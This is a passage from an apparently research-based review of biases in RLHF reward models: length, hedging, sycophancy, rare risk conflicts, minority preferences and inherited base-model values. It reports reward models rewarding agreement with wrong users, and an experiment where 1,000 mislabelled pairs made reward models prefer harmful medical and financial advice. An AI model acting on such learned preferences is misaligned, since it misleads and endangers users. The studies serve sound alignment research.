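Biases about tone are stronger, and they are relevant to honesty. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also tended to score an incorrect answer higher without the hedge than with it. A reward model like this will score a confident answer above one that admits doubt, even if its annotators would have valued the admission.

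Agreement with the user has the same kind of effect. Fein and colleagues took questions that each model could judge correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports a similar result for prompts that contain a misconception. For each prompt, the researchers scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The honest answer in every case is the correction. Neither study had the original annotators judge the same answers, so the failures could come from annotators who liked agreement or from models that overgeneralised from it.

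### Surface features that do carry information

Defenders of reward models can reply that many of these features are good evidence of quality. A thorough answer, for example, needs more words than a superficial one. *Reward Bias Substitution* accepts that part of the correlation between length and reward reflects real information, and that corrections should leave that part in place. In the study by Fein and colleagues, Skywork-Reward-V2 (built on Llama 3.1 8B) was among the newer models trained to avoid rewarding length. Its scores on RewardBench 2 still had a correlation of 0.27 with length, presumably because the longer answers there tend to be better.

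The same holds for other features. In PRISM, the reward models' ranking of the 21 language models closely matched the users' own (0.81 to 0.85 on a scale where 1 is an identical order), so recognising which model wrote an answer was a shortcut that usually led to the answer people preferred. People also liked lists about as much as the reward models did. Chehbouni and colleagues found that few of the chosen harmless answers were refusals that explained the danger, and such a refusal is bound to be longer than a flat one.

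This reply is right about most pairs, where a model that ignored length would probably predict the annotators' choices less well. It is less convincing for conflict pairs, because an informative feature can still distort a priority if the model has already given credit for what the feature indicates. In the email example, the advice earned 2 points for helpfulness and another 2 for its extra 200 words. If those words are what made the advice helpful, the model has counted the same help twice, which is enough to outweigh a harm that the annotators took more seriously.

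Length is also a poor guide to harmlessness. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* looked at length only within refusals, because comparing refusals with harmful answers would mix the effect of length with the effect of refusing. An AI judge gave nearly all the refusals its safest rating, and it rated longer ones slightly more harmful. Length may therefore be a sign that an answer is helpful, but not that a refusal has prevented harm.

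### Repair with counterfactual pairs

If a bias comes from a link between a feature and the chosen answers, new training pairs can weaken that link. Bharadwaj and colleagues selected training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, then used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. For jargon, GPT-4o filled the rejected answer with technical terms, while the chosen answer stayed plain. They made 500 to 1,000 of these counterfactual pairs for each feature, sometimes added ordinary conversations, and trained the reward models further on the result.

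Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while scores on the general benchmark RewardBench hardly changed. The improvement was very uneven:

| Feature | Change in disagreement (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Lists | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

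Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are too large to be easily explained by chance. For length, the feature most relevant to refusals, the models chose the padded answer 15 points less often than before, but their agreement with people on individual pairs barely increased.

The design of the new pairs probably contributes to this. The added feature always appears in the losing answer, so a model reduces its loss by penalising the feature, although the aim is for the model to ignore it. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the results for lists and flattery as overcorrection, since the models had not favoured either more than people did. Adding the feature to the chosen answer equally often would avoid rewarding the model for penalising it. Otherwise, correcting for length could replace a bias towards helpful answers with a bias towards refusals.

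Fein and colleagues tried a repair that needs no retraining. They took the model's internal state h at the end of each padded correct answer and each concise correct answer, and averaged the states within each group. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that represents padding. Removing this direction from h changes the score as follows:

new score = r − (p · h)(w · p)

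Here r is the original score and w the weights of the output layer. The correction is large when the answer looks padded (p · h) and the output layer raises or lowers the score for padding (w · p). With the correction, the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07 in the OpenAssistant model. Average accuracy across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Correcting a single feature may still shift the bias to another, a risk that *Reward Bias Substitution* examines.

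The method did not work for agreement with the user. When Fein and colleagues removed the direction for agreement, the models sided less often with users who were wrong, but they also sided less often with users who were right or became worse in other ways. The models' internal signal for agreement overlaps with signals they need to judge whether an answer is correct, so no single direction contains only the bias.

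## Fourth explanation: rare kinds of conflict are outweighed

Whether people put helpfulness or harmlessness first depends on how serious the risk is. Most will accept a slight risk for a useful answer, but not a grave risk. If slight risks are far more common in the training pairs, a reward model may learn to put helpfulness first even when the risk is grave. On this view, the labels are right and the model fits most of them well, but it ranks the two values wrongly in the few conflicts where the ranking may matter most.

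### One margin for two kinds of conflict

Suppose all the conflict pairs concern requests for someone's contact details. In 90% of them, the user wants to reach a former colleague or a landlord. The risk is small, and annotators choose the helpful answer 80% of the time. In the other 10%, earlier messages suggest that the person is hiding from the user, so the risk is serious, and annotators choose the helpful answer only 10% of the time.

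A reward model that cannot tell these situations apart has to give the helpful answer the same margin in both. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the probability the model implies equals the overall share of helpful choices:

0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 10% = 73%

This corresponds to a margin of log(0.73/0.27), or about 0.99.

| | Slight risk | Grave risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share of conflict pairs | 90% | 10% |
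| Annotators choose the helpful answer | 80% | 10% |
| Margin that fits their choices | 1.39 | −2.20 |
| Margin of a model that cannot tell the risks apart | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The model is slightly too cautious about landlords and reverses the annotators' priority for people in hiding. Grave cases would have to make up 43% of the conflicts for the single margin to change sign.

The usual measurements would miss this reversal. Helpfulness wins 73% of the conflicts in the labels and all of them in the model's choices, so it comes first in both priority orders and the discrepancy between them is zero. The model agrees with 73% of the labels on conflict pairs, and even an ideal model would agree with only 81%. If conflicts make up 15% of the dataset, the reversal lowers overall accuracy by about one point. A researcher would see it only by calculating the win rates separately for slight and grave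 risks.

A model that can recognise grave risks has a separate margin for each kind, like the earlier toy model with the danger feature. Its loss on the conflict pairs is

0.9 × loss(slight margin) + 0.1 × loss(grave margin)

Each margin appears in only one term, and multiplying a term by 0.9 or 0.1 does not change which margin minimizes it. With enough data and training, this model learns 80% and 10%. It would learn the same numbers whether grave cases made up 1% of the conflicts or half of them.

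Imbalance therefore does no harm by itself. It needs one of three accomplices:

- **A missing feature.** The network may not represent how grave a risk is, or the warning sign may sit in an earlier message that the developer cut off to save space.
- **Too few pairs.** Ten grave cases are enough to show what annotators prefer in them, but not what sets them apart. The ten users may also all have written in anger, or all have asked about women, and the model may pick up on that instead.
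- **Too little training.** Early updates mostly reflect the common cases.

To work through the last of these, suppose the model has one weight for helping in general and a second that applies only when the risk is grave. Both start at zero, and gradient descent runs on all the pairs with a step size of 1. The first update raises the general weight by 0.23 and lowers the second by 0.04. The margin in grave cases is the sum of the two weights, so it rises to +0.19 when it should be falling. It climbs to about 0.5 and takes more than 20 updates to turn negative. A developer who stopped after ten would have a model that implies 72% for slight risks and 61% for grave ones, even though it had the right feature from the start. Real training runs have far more updates, but developers usually go through the data only once, and a real network has to learn the feature before it can put a weight on it.

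*Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (2025) proposes that, similarly, the parts of a large reward model that respond mainly to rare situations receive little training signal, so their predictions in those situations tend to be overconfident and inconsistent. This hypothesis about the mechanism makes the explanation more plausible, but it doesn't show how often priorities reverse.

### Annotators with rare preferences

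The clearest measurements concern rare kinds of annotator rather than rare kinds of request, but the same arithmetic applies to both. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) assigned each user in a preference dataset called DSP one of five preference styles. Two styles had 60% and 25% of users, and the other three had 5% each. They then trained reward models in several ways and measured how often each model predicted the users' choices.

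| Training method | Accuracy, rare styles | Accuracy, common styles |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley–Terry model | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL (uses information about the user) | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| GPO (uses information about the user) | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF (uses information about the user) | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| P-RLHF with extra weight on rare styles | 72.7% | 76.4% |

An accuracy of 31.5% is well below chance, which means the standard model usually predicts the opposite of what the rare users chose, rather than merely failing to learn what they like.

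P-RLHF adds a learned list of numbers for each user to the model's input. This supplies the missing feature and raises accuracy on the rare styles by 38 points, with the mix of users unchanged. Giving the rare users' pairs more weight adds only 3 points and lowers accuracy on the common styles by 2. In this experiment, the missing feature therefore accounted for most of the lost accuracy. VPL and GPO also use information about the user, by inferring a description of each one, but they gain almost nothing, so a model given a feature may not learn to use it.

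The effect was milder on a second dataset, Personal-LLM. The standard model correctly predicted 57% of the choices made by the 15% of users with the rarest preferences, and 88% of those made by everyone else. P-RLHF raised accuracy for the users with the rarest preferences to 70%, while GPO lowered it to 34%.

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) varied the relative size of two groups of annotators with different tastes. They used GPT-4 to simulate both groups and trained a single reward model, with no information about who had made each choice. With equal groups, the model's accuracy was 67% for one group and 70% for the other. When the first group was twice as large, accuracy for the smaller group fell to 49%. At six to one it was 45%, and at ten to one 42%. Most of the fall came with the first step away from equality, as one would expect if a single model can fit only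 one side of each disagreement and a modest majority is enough to decide which. The equal-groups result also shows that the two groups agreed on some pairs, because a single score could not be right more than half the time on average if they always disagreed.

The same paper derives the general rule behind the 73% in the example. A single reward model fitted to several groups predicts the average of their preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. The smaller a group and the more unusual its preferences, the larger the model's error for that group is likely to be.

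### When the majority takes over completely

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, ask how large a majority has to be before the model adopts its entire ranking. They assume unlimited data and a reward model that cannot see which group a choice came from. Under those conditions a Bradley–Terry model orders the options by how often each one beats the others, averaged over all the groups. The model's order then matches the majority's exactly if the majority's share p of the data satisfies

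p > (n − 1) / (n + N)

Here n is the number of options, and N is the smallest number of options that the majority places between any pair that some groups rank differently.

With two options, N is 0 and the threshold is 50%, so any majority prevails. With ten options and a dispute between neighbours in the majority's ranking, N is still 0 but the threshold is 90%. With 1,000 options it is 99.9%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a smaller majority may also prevail, and in many individual disputes it certainly will. But a language model can write a huge range of answers, so the theorem guarantees very little in that case.

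Another theorem in the paper, more relevant to safety, covers groups that want different things but all dislike unsafe options so strongly that no other benefit makes up for it. In that case, the model scores every safe option above every unsafe one however unequal the groups are, so imbalance can override only preferences on which people disagree.

Lin and Brown checked both results with simulated robots. In one task, all the simulated users wanted the robot to stay out of forbidden areas, but most wanted it to move at a speed of 0 and others wanted a speed of 5. The majority supplied ten times as much data as the minority. The learned reward ranked safe movements above unsafe ones, as predicted, and overrated movements the majority liked. When the researchers added this reward to the reward for a new task, the imbalance reduced average performance by at least 0.1 on a scale where 1 is roughly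 the ideal. The reduction was less than 0.02 with a method that first inferred what kind of user had made each choice, which again suggests that the missing feature is the problem.

These tasks resemble language data only loosely. A formula generated every preference, so the users all had the same idea of safety, with a sharp boundary. A robot's position also shows whether it has entered a forbidden area, while a reward model has to infer from a conversation that someone is in hiding. The paper does include a language test, with 80% of the data from one simulated user and 20% from another, but it has a single query and three categories of response, each in a safe and a harmful version. The model therefore never has to recognise what kind of request it faces, and the 90/10 example depends on that recognition.

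The assumption of a shared view of safety is doubtful as well. The people behind real preference datasets disagree about refusals, sometimes strongly.

### How rare the difficult topics are

Counts of values in preference data seem to support this explanation. Obi and colleagues labelled 6,501 items from HH-RLHF by hand, with one value each.

| Value | Share of items |
|---|---|
| Information seeking | 37.0% |
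| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.8% |
| Duty and accountability | 9.5% |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.9% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% |

They then trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to the whole dataset, where it labelled only 1.76% of the conversations as justice and rights. In two other datasets, built from OpenAI's WebGPT and from GPT-4 answers to the Alpaca instructions, the shares were 0.04% and 0.17%. Obi and colleagues argue that so few examples make it virtually impossible to capture the full range of preferences about rights.

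The classifier processed 338,704 conversations from HH-RLHF, so a 1.76% share is about 6,000 conversations, or 3,000 pairs. If a reward model can recognise the topic, that should be plenty to learn a general preference about it, though perhaps not for every kind of case within it. For the Alpaca data, the same calculation gives fewer than 100 conversations, so scarcity is a serious worry there.

The counts also show how often each topic comes up, not how often values conflict. Justice and rights have the same 1.76% share among chosen and rejected answers, and the shares for knowledge are 33.8% and 33.7%. We would expect such similar shares if the label mostly depends on the user's question, which is the same for both answers. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to buy a slave and the assistant asks whether the user is sure. If the other answer also discourages the user, the pair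 contains no conflict between helping the user and avoiding harm.

### What a dataset can measure

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) makes this point systematically. A dataset can measure a preference only if the two answers in a pair differ in the relevant respect, and it expresses that preference if annotators choose one kind of answer more often. For example, a dataset with thousands of dangerous requests cannot measure a preference for refusing them if both answers to every request are refusals.

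Their method finds the measurable preferences before looking at any labels:

1. They convert each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's list from the other's.
2. They train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This small network rewrites each difference as a few active features, on average 4 out of a possible 32.
3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the answers. A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the results match its activity.
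4. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, holding the difference in length constant.

Controlling for length removes the bonus for long answers as an explanation for why refusals lose. The features are also reasonably informative, with about two-thirds of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over chance in predicting the labels. In the Community dataset, some annotators had explained their choices in writing, and 60% of those explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

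Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. One dataset came from LMArena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
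| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 | 9% |
| Community | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |

Conflicts over dangerous requests are less rare than the topic counts suggest. In 9% of HH-RLHF pairs, one answer engages with a violent or illegal request and the other does not. That rate would give about 14,000 such pairs in the full training set, so rarity is not a convincing explanation for this broad kind of conflict.

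More seriously, the two datasets contradict each other. The order of the answers in a pair is random, so a change of −31 points means that refusals on LMArena win roughly 35% of the time. By the same reasoning, refusals of violent or illegal requests in HH-RLHF win about 57% of the time. If a developer mixed equal numbers of these pairs, refusals would win about 46% overall. A reward model that could not tell the sources apart would favour compliance everywhere, contrary to the HH-RLHF annotators' preference. Developers often combine datasets like this, and the dataset with the stronger preference can determine the model's ranking even when it is not larger.

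The sustainability result shows how training on a common kind of pair could lead a model to misjudge a rare one. Answers in Community that emphasised eco-friendly options lost heavily, yet three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. Someone who asks for a cheap hotel may reject an answer about carbon footprints without having anything against the environment. A reward model could easily learn from such pairs to mark down mentions of sustainability, even when a user asks how to travel with less environmental impact. The researchers raise this as a risk but did not test it. A simple test would be to score pairs in which the user has asked about sustainability.

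### What a thousand labels can do

Two experiments show that a small set of labels can have a substantial effect even against a large dataset, so the number of pairs alone does not decide which priority wins.

In the first, Movva and colleagues trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters on LMArena. On the safety part of RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick the right answer out of four, it scored 8.9%, far below the 25% it would get by guessing. LMArena users did prefer answers that complied with toxic requests, so the model was agreeing with its annotators. The researchers then swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. Safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, and scores on the other parts of the benchmark stayed within the margin of error. The data came from two releases of about 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons, so 1,000 pairs were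 a small share of the total even after filtering.

Many other pairs in which users had voted against a refusal kept their original labels, but they did not outweigh the 1,000 that changed. This is probably because the changed pairs were the clearest examples of a toxic request with one safe and one unsafe answer. Swapping a label also counts twice, because it removes one that favours compliance and adds one that favours refusal. Still, the experiment suggests that a few pairs with a clear contrast can matter more than many vague ones.

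*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) reports the second experiment. Puri and Prakash took two strong public reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which their developers had trained on 26 million preference pairs. They trained each model further on 1,000 pairs about a single subject, either medicine or personal finance. Each pair contained sound advice and plausible but harmful advice, and the harmful answer was labelled as the chosen one. In one medical pair, a parent describes a two-year-old's first seizure. The sound answer says that a doctor should see the child that day, and the harmful one says there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department.

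The researchers tested the reward models on 799 new pairs from eight subjects. A different language model wrote these pairs, so that the reward models could not rely on the first language model's style. The original reward models never preferred the harmful advice. After training on medical pairs, the Llama-based model preferred it in 88% of the test pairs, including 97% of those about legal matters and 55% of those about relationships. After training on financial pairs, it did so in 98%. The researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour that spreads well beyond the narrow subject of the training data. A control model, trained on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the more polite one was preferred, favoured harmful advice in only 9.5% of the test pairs.

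This is strong evidence against a crude version of the explanation, in which the more numerous kind of pair always determines the model's preference. But the last training stage consisted only of the 1,000 harmful pairs, so the earlier 26 million could no longer counteract them. If a developer mixed 1,000 such pairs with 9,000 similar ones in which the sound advice was preferred, a model that could not tell the two kinds apart would give the harmful answer a probability of 10% and would still prefer the sound advice. The experiment shows that the order of training can matter more than the number of pairs, but not how a rare kind of pair affects a model when mixed with others, which is the question here. The LMArena experiment comes closer to testing that.

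The way the scores changed during training also helps to explain why so few pairs were enough to reverse the model's preference. The original Llama-based model scored the sound advice 37 points higher on average. After 10 of the 63 training steps, or about 160 pairs, the lead had shrunk to 8 or 9 points, though the model still nearly always preferred the sound advice. In the polite control, the lead also ended at only 3 points. Brief training on any narrow preference seems to shrink the differences between the model's scores, so the harmful labels then only have to reverse a small one. Puri and Prakash have not shown that this shrinking is necessary for the reversal, and they tested two models from one developer.

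The spread was also limited. The two misaligned Llama-based models had been trained to favour bad advice on everyday problems, but their other safety judgements mostly stayed intact. On the safety part of RewardBench 2, they lost only 6.6 and 11.0 points from a starting score of 96.3%. On broad questions, such as what to do when bored, they scored the harmful answer higher in 17% and 37% of pairs.

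If a preference learned on one subject carries over to others, a developer does not need separate pairs for every kind of grave risk, since a few hundred clear examples might cover many of them. But a preference learned from common conflicts can also carry over to rare ones. A model trained on thousands of harmless requests for contact details may favour helping with dangerous ones, unless something in its training distinguishes the two.

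### Collecting conflict pairs on purpose

Some developers treat conflict pairs as noise and train only on pairs where all the principles agree. This removes the pairs from which a model could learn which principle takes priority. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and uses an algorithm to choose which labels to buy. Each label records which of two answers is better under one principle, such as harmlessness.

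The algorithm ranks the possible purchases by

|q − p| × novelty

Here q is the probability that the assistant in training currently favours the first answer, and p is the estimated probability that the principle favours it. Novelty measures how different the resulting update would be from those the algorithm has already obtained for that principle.

Suppose the assistant favours the email advice with q = 0.7, while p is 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness. The gaps are 0.2 and 0.6, so the harmlessness verdict is more informative. Because the two values of p are 0.8 apart, at least one gap is 0.4 or more whatever q is. A conflict pair is therefore informative unless it repeats what earlier pairs covered. For example, the hundredth request for a landlord's phone number scores low on novelty, while the first one about someone in hiding scores high. The algorithm had no rule favouring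 conflicts, but they made up 50% to 60% of the pairs it selected from PKU-SafeRLHF.

Vu and colleagues compared their method with random selection and two other selection methods, using three language models and three datasets and allowing each method 1,800 verdicts. Their method produced the highest average reward in all nine combinations of model and dataset, and excluding conflict pairs from the selection lowered the reward in all nine.

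The gain varied widely. On PKU-SafeRLHF, which covers only helpfulness and harmlessness, the largest model's average reward was 10.72, compared with 9.37 for random selection. For a smaller Llama model, the reward on the weaker of the two principles rose from 3.79 to 7.66. On HelpSteer, which has five principles, the largest model's average rose only from 69.46 to 69.55, well within the variation between runs.

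Public reward models, rather than people, labelled the pairs and also scored the results, so the gains show that the assistant learned to produce responses those models score highly. GPT-4o, as an outside judge, ranked the method first in six of the nine settings. The experiment trained an assistant directly, without building a reward model. The results are good evidence that conflict pairs contain useful information, but they do not show that collecting more of them would bring a reward model closer to its annotators' priorities.

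In the 90/10 example, whether a balanced dataset helps depends on whether the reward model can distinguish grave conflicts from slight ones. With 1,000 randomly chosen conflict pairs, 100 are grave, and the annotators' 10% preference for helping in those cases has a standard error of 3 points. With 500 pairs of each kind, the standard error falls to 1.3 points, and a model that can distinguish the two kinds benefits from the extra precision. A model that can't distinguish them learns the average of 80% and 10%, which is 45%, so it scores the refusal higher every time. In ordinary use, where nine in ten conflicts are slight, its agreement with the annotators falls from 73% to 27%. Before paying for a more balanced dataset, a developer should check that the reward model can make this distinction, for instance by training a simple classifier on its internal states.

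## Fifth explanation: the base model brings its own priorities

A reward model's ability to tell grave risks from slight ones depends largely on what its base model learned before reward training, and its priorities may too. Developers train a base model on far more text than any preference dataset contains, and by the end it already gives some answers a higher probability than others. On this explanation, the preference labels only adjust these leanings. Where the labels provide little information, the leanings determine the ranking, so reward models built on different base models can rank values differently even when trained on identical choices.

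### How a new output layer can inherit old leanings

The output layer that produces the score is new, so it cannot contain any preferences from the base model. But it can only combine the numbers the base model supplies, and a single number may represent several things at once.

Suppose two base models each compute an internal number for how closely an answer resembles a typical good one. In pairs about recipes or history, this number is higher for the chosen answer in both models, so training gives it the same weight, say 1. On the request for a former colleague's email address, the first model's number is 1.5 higher for the refusal and the second's is 1.5 higher for the advice, because their developers trained them on different text. If no preference pair concerns privacy, both reward models fit the labels equally well, but the first implies that 82% of annotators would choose the refusal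 and the second implies 18%.

We can now add privacy pairs in which annotators chose the refusal 70% of the time, which corresponds to a margin of 0.85. The first reward model has to learn a correction of −0.65 for such requests, and the second a correction of +2.35. Both reach 0.85 if there are enough pairs, but with too few, the second may still favour the advice because its margin started out negative. The base model should therefore matter most on questions that few labelled pairs cover.

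An experiment at Google shows that preference labels don't fully determine what a reward model prefers. For *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five versions of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which determined the starting parameters and the sample of text. They then trained five reward models from each version on half of HH-RLHF's base helpfulness subset. On held-out pairs, the 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 new answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

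Some of that disagreement is harmless, since 16 answers to one prompt often include several good ones. But reward models from the same pretraining run scored each other's picks higher than models from other runs did, so pretraining had an effect that the shared labels did not remove. Because the seeds were random, the experiment does not show that a family of base models leans towards particular values.

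### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* introduced a method called exhaustive token search to look for such leanings. The researchers had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for models built on Google's Gemma 2. Because the method ranks every token, researchers don't have to guess in advance which answers a model might favour.

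They did this for ten public reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, four based on Gemma and six on Llama. Two of the models came from one developer, who had used the same preference data for both. The Gemma-based one scored "love" and similar words highest, and the Llama-based one scored "freedom" highest.

The researchers also compared the models' rankings with those of volunteers on EloEverything, which come from 1.8 million comparisons of about 7,500 people, things and concepts. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ was 0.29 between a model and the volunteers and 0.55 between two models. Ignoring ties, this means a model and the volunteers put a random pair of items in the same order about 65% of the time, compared with about 78% for two models. For example, the volunteers ranked the universe first,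 while the models ranked it around 320th on average.

Models that agree more with each other than with people may share leanings from similar pretraining text. If an AI labeller shares those leanings too, it will agree with a reward model over the annotators even when the annotators are right. But the volunteers did not label the training data, and they also saw pictures and answered a slightly different question, so the comparison does not show that training distorted anyone's priorities.

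The evidence on base models comes from comparing the reward models with one another. For each pair, the researchers measured how similarly the two models ranked the tokens, then tested which shared characteristics predicted the similarity. A follow-up paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), attributed 27% of the variance to the base model.

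The 27% figure considers the base model alone. When the original analysis also included developer, size and leaderboard position, position accounted for most of the pattern, and the base model's contribution was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance (p < 0.10). These factors are hard to separate with only ten models. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters and rank near the top, while no Llama-based model has more than 8 billion. The 27% is therefore a reason to investigate base models further, but not a good estimate of their influence.

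### Words of agency and words of communion

Christian and colleagues then tested whether the difference between "love" and "freedom" was part of a wider pattern. They used two word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One contains words about agency, or individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion, or relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). The other covers five moral concerns: authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity.

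The same ten reward models scored these words as answers to 54 prompts. Half the prompts asked for the best thing and half for the worst, in wordings such as "the greatest thing in the world" and "the most terrible thing of all time". On the "best" prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the "worst" prompts, both differences reversed.

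This reversal matters because reward models also tend to give higher scores to common words, which suggests that the base model's word probabilities leak into the scores. A model that just gave the word "love" a high score would rank it highly under both questions. The Gemma-based models scored communion as a better answer to one question and a worse answer to the other, as one would expect if the score reflects something like a value.

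The differences had effect sizes of 0.40 to 0.43, measured by Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the values. The groups overlap a great deal at this size. If both followed a bell curve, a random value from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

Llama-based models favour agency only relative to Gemma-based ones. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for a Gemma-based model, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for a Llama-based model. By this measure, both families put communion first, so a comparison of their priority orders would show no discrepancy.

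The results for moral concerns are less consistent. As answers about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words of authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words of care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But only care showed the expected reversal in answers about the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference had the same direction for both questions, which looks more like a preference for certain words. The 54 prompts are also rewordings of only two questions, so they show that the result holds across different wordings but not that it extends to other subjects.

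### Reading a reward from two language models

If the leanings come from the base models, they should be visible before any reward training. Christian and colleagues checked the probabilities that small Gemma and Llama language models gave to 82 of the nouns. They found the same split between agency and communion in both the pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions.

They also described the difference between two language models as a reward. The first section gave the formula for the policy that results from optimising a reference policy for a reward r. Taking logarithms and solving for r gives

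r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt

This works for any two language models that can produce the same answers. If Gemma is the reference and Llama is the optimised policy, r is the reward that would have turned Gemma into Llama. The highest-scoring words under r are the ones Llama favours most relative to Gemma.

In practice, the ratio is very large for some words that neither model would ever use. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the logarithm of the ratio by the average of the two probabilities. A made-up example shows the effect:

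| Answer | Probability in Gemma | Probability in Llama | Log of the ratio | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 5% | 40% | 2.08 | 0.47 |
| "Love" | 60% | 10% | −1.79 | −0.63 |
| A fragment of code | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in a billion | 9.21 | 0.00 |

To test the weighted score, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". When they compared the copy with the original, the score identified those words better than almost all the alternatives they tried.

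They then used it to compare Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "love" in all 21 combinations, and the gap generally grew with model size, so the split is unlikely to be a quirk of small models. Still, the 21 combinations reuse the same few models and a single question. Because of the weighting, the score is also no longer exactly the reward in the formula. The generalisation gap investigated in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2026) suggests that a reward derived from language models may also behave differently from a trained reward model.

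### Identical data, different base models

The most direct evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They started from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, used the same preference pairs and settings for both, and saved a snapshot every 1,000 steps. The datasets were the Skywork collection of about 77,000 pairs and subsets of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a larger collection called Unified Feedback.

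On the Skywork data, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four snapshots (roughly 64,000 pairs), and then stayed about the same for the rest of the run. Both models moved towards each other. The Gemma-based one came to score agency words like "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based one came to score "families" higher and "accuracy" lower. The labels therefore affected how the models scored these words, even though few of the pairs can have been about whether love matters more than freedom.

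The amount of data made more difference than its source:

| Base models compared | Preference pairs | Gap at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma and Llama | 13,000 to 77,000 | Remained |
| Gemma and Llama | 106,000 | Mostly gone |
| Qwen and either of the others | 106,000 | Remained |
| Gemma and Llama, with a regulariser | Over 630,000 | Large |

Christian and colleagues conclude that reducing the difference between Gemma and Llama took about 100,000 pairs or more. That figure is rough, because each result comes from one trained model per base model, and the experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues shows that the random seed matters too. It also doesn't apply to every base model. Reward models built on Qwen2.5-3B preferred communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based ones, and their gap did not narrow on the Skywork data.

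The last row is the hardest to interpret, though it looks like the strongest evidence for the explanation. Another developer trained those models with a regulariser, an extra term in the loss that preserves the base model's ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that it may well preserve the base model's leanings too. Three of the ten public reward models in their survey come from this series, including the two that favoured "love" and "freedom". The best-known example of an inherited value therefore comes from models that were deliberately trained to retain part of what they inherited.

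The controlled runs may also have preserved the base model's priorities, though to a lesser degree. Christian and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a block of 3,000 by 3,000 parameters, an addition of the rank they used has 192,000 trainable numbers, about 2% of the 9 million in the block. If every parameter were trained, the labels might outweigh the base model's priorities sooner. A larger reward model might have the same effect, but it might not, since the gap between the underlying language models grew with size.

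### From favourite words to conflict pairs

Unlike the survey of public models, these experiments can rule out the labels as the source of a difference between two reward models' word rankings, because both models were trained on identical labels. At most one of the two rankings can match what the annotators would have said. But nobody asked the annotators for one-word answers to these questions, and both models may still match the annotators' choices on the pairs they did label.

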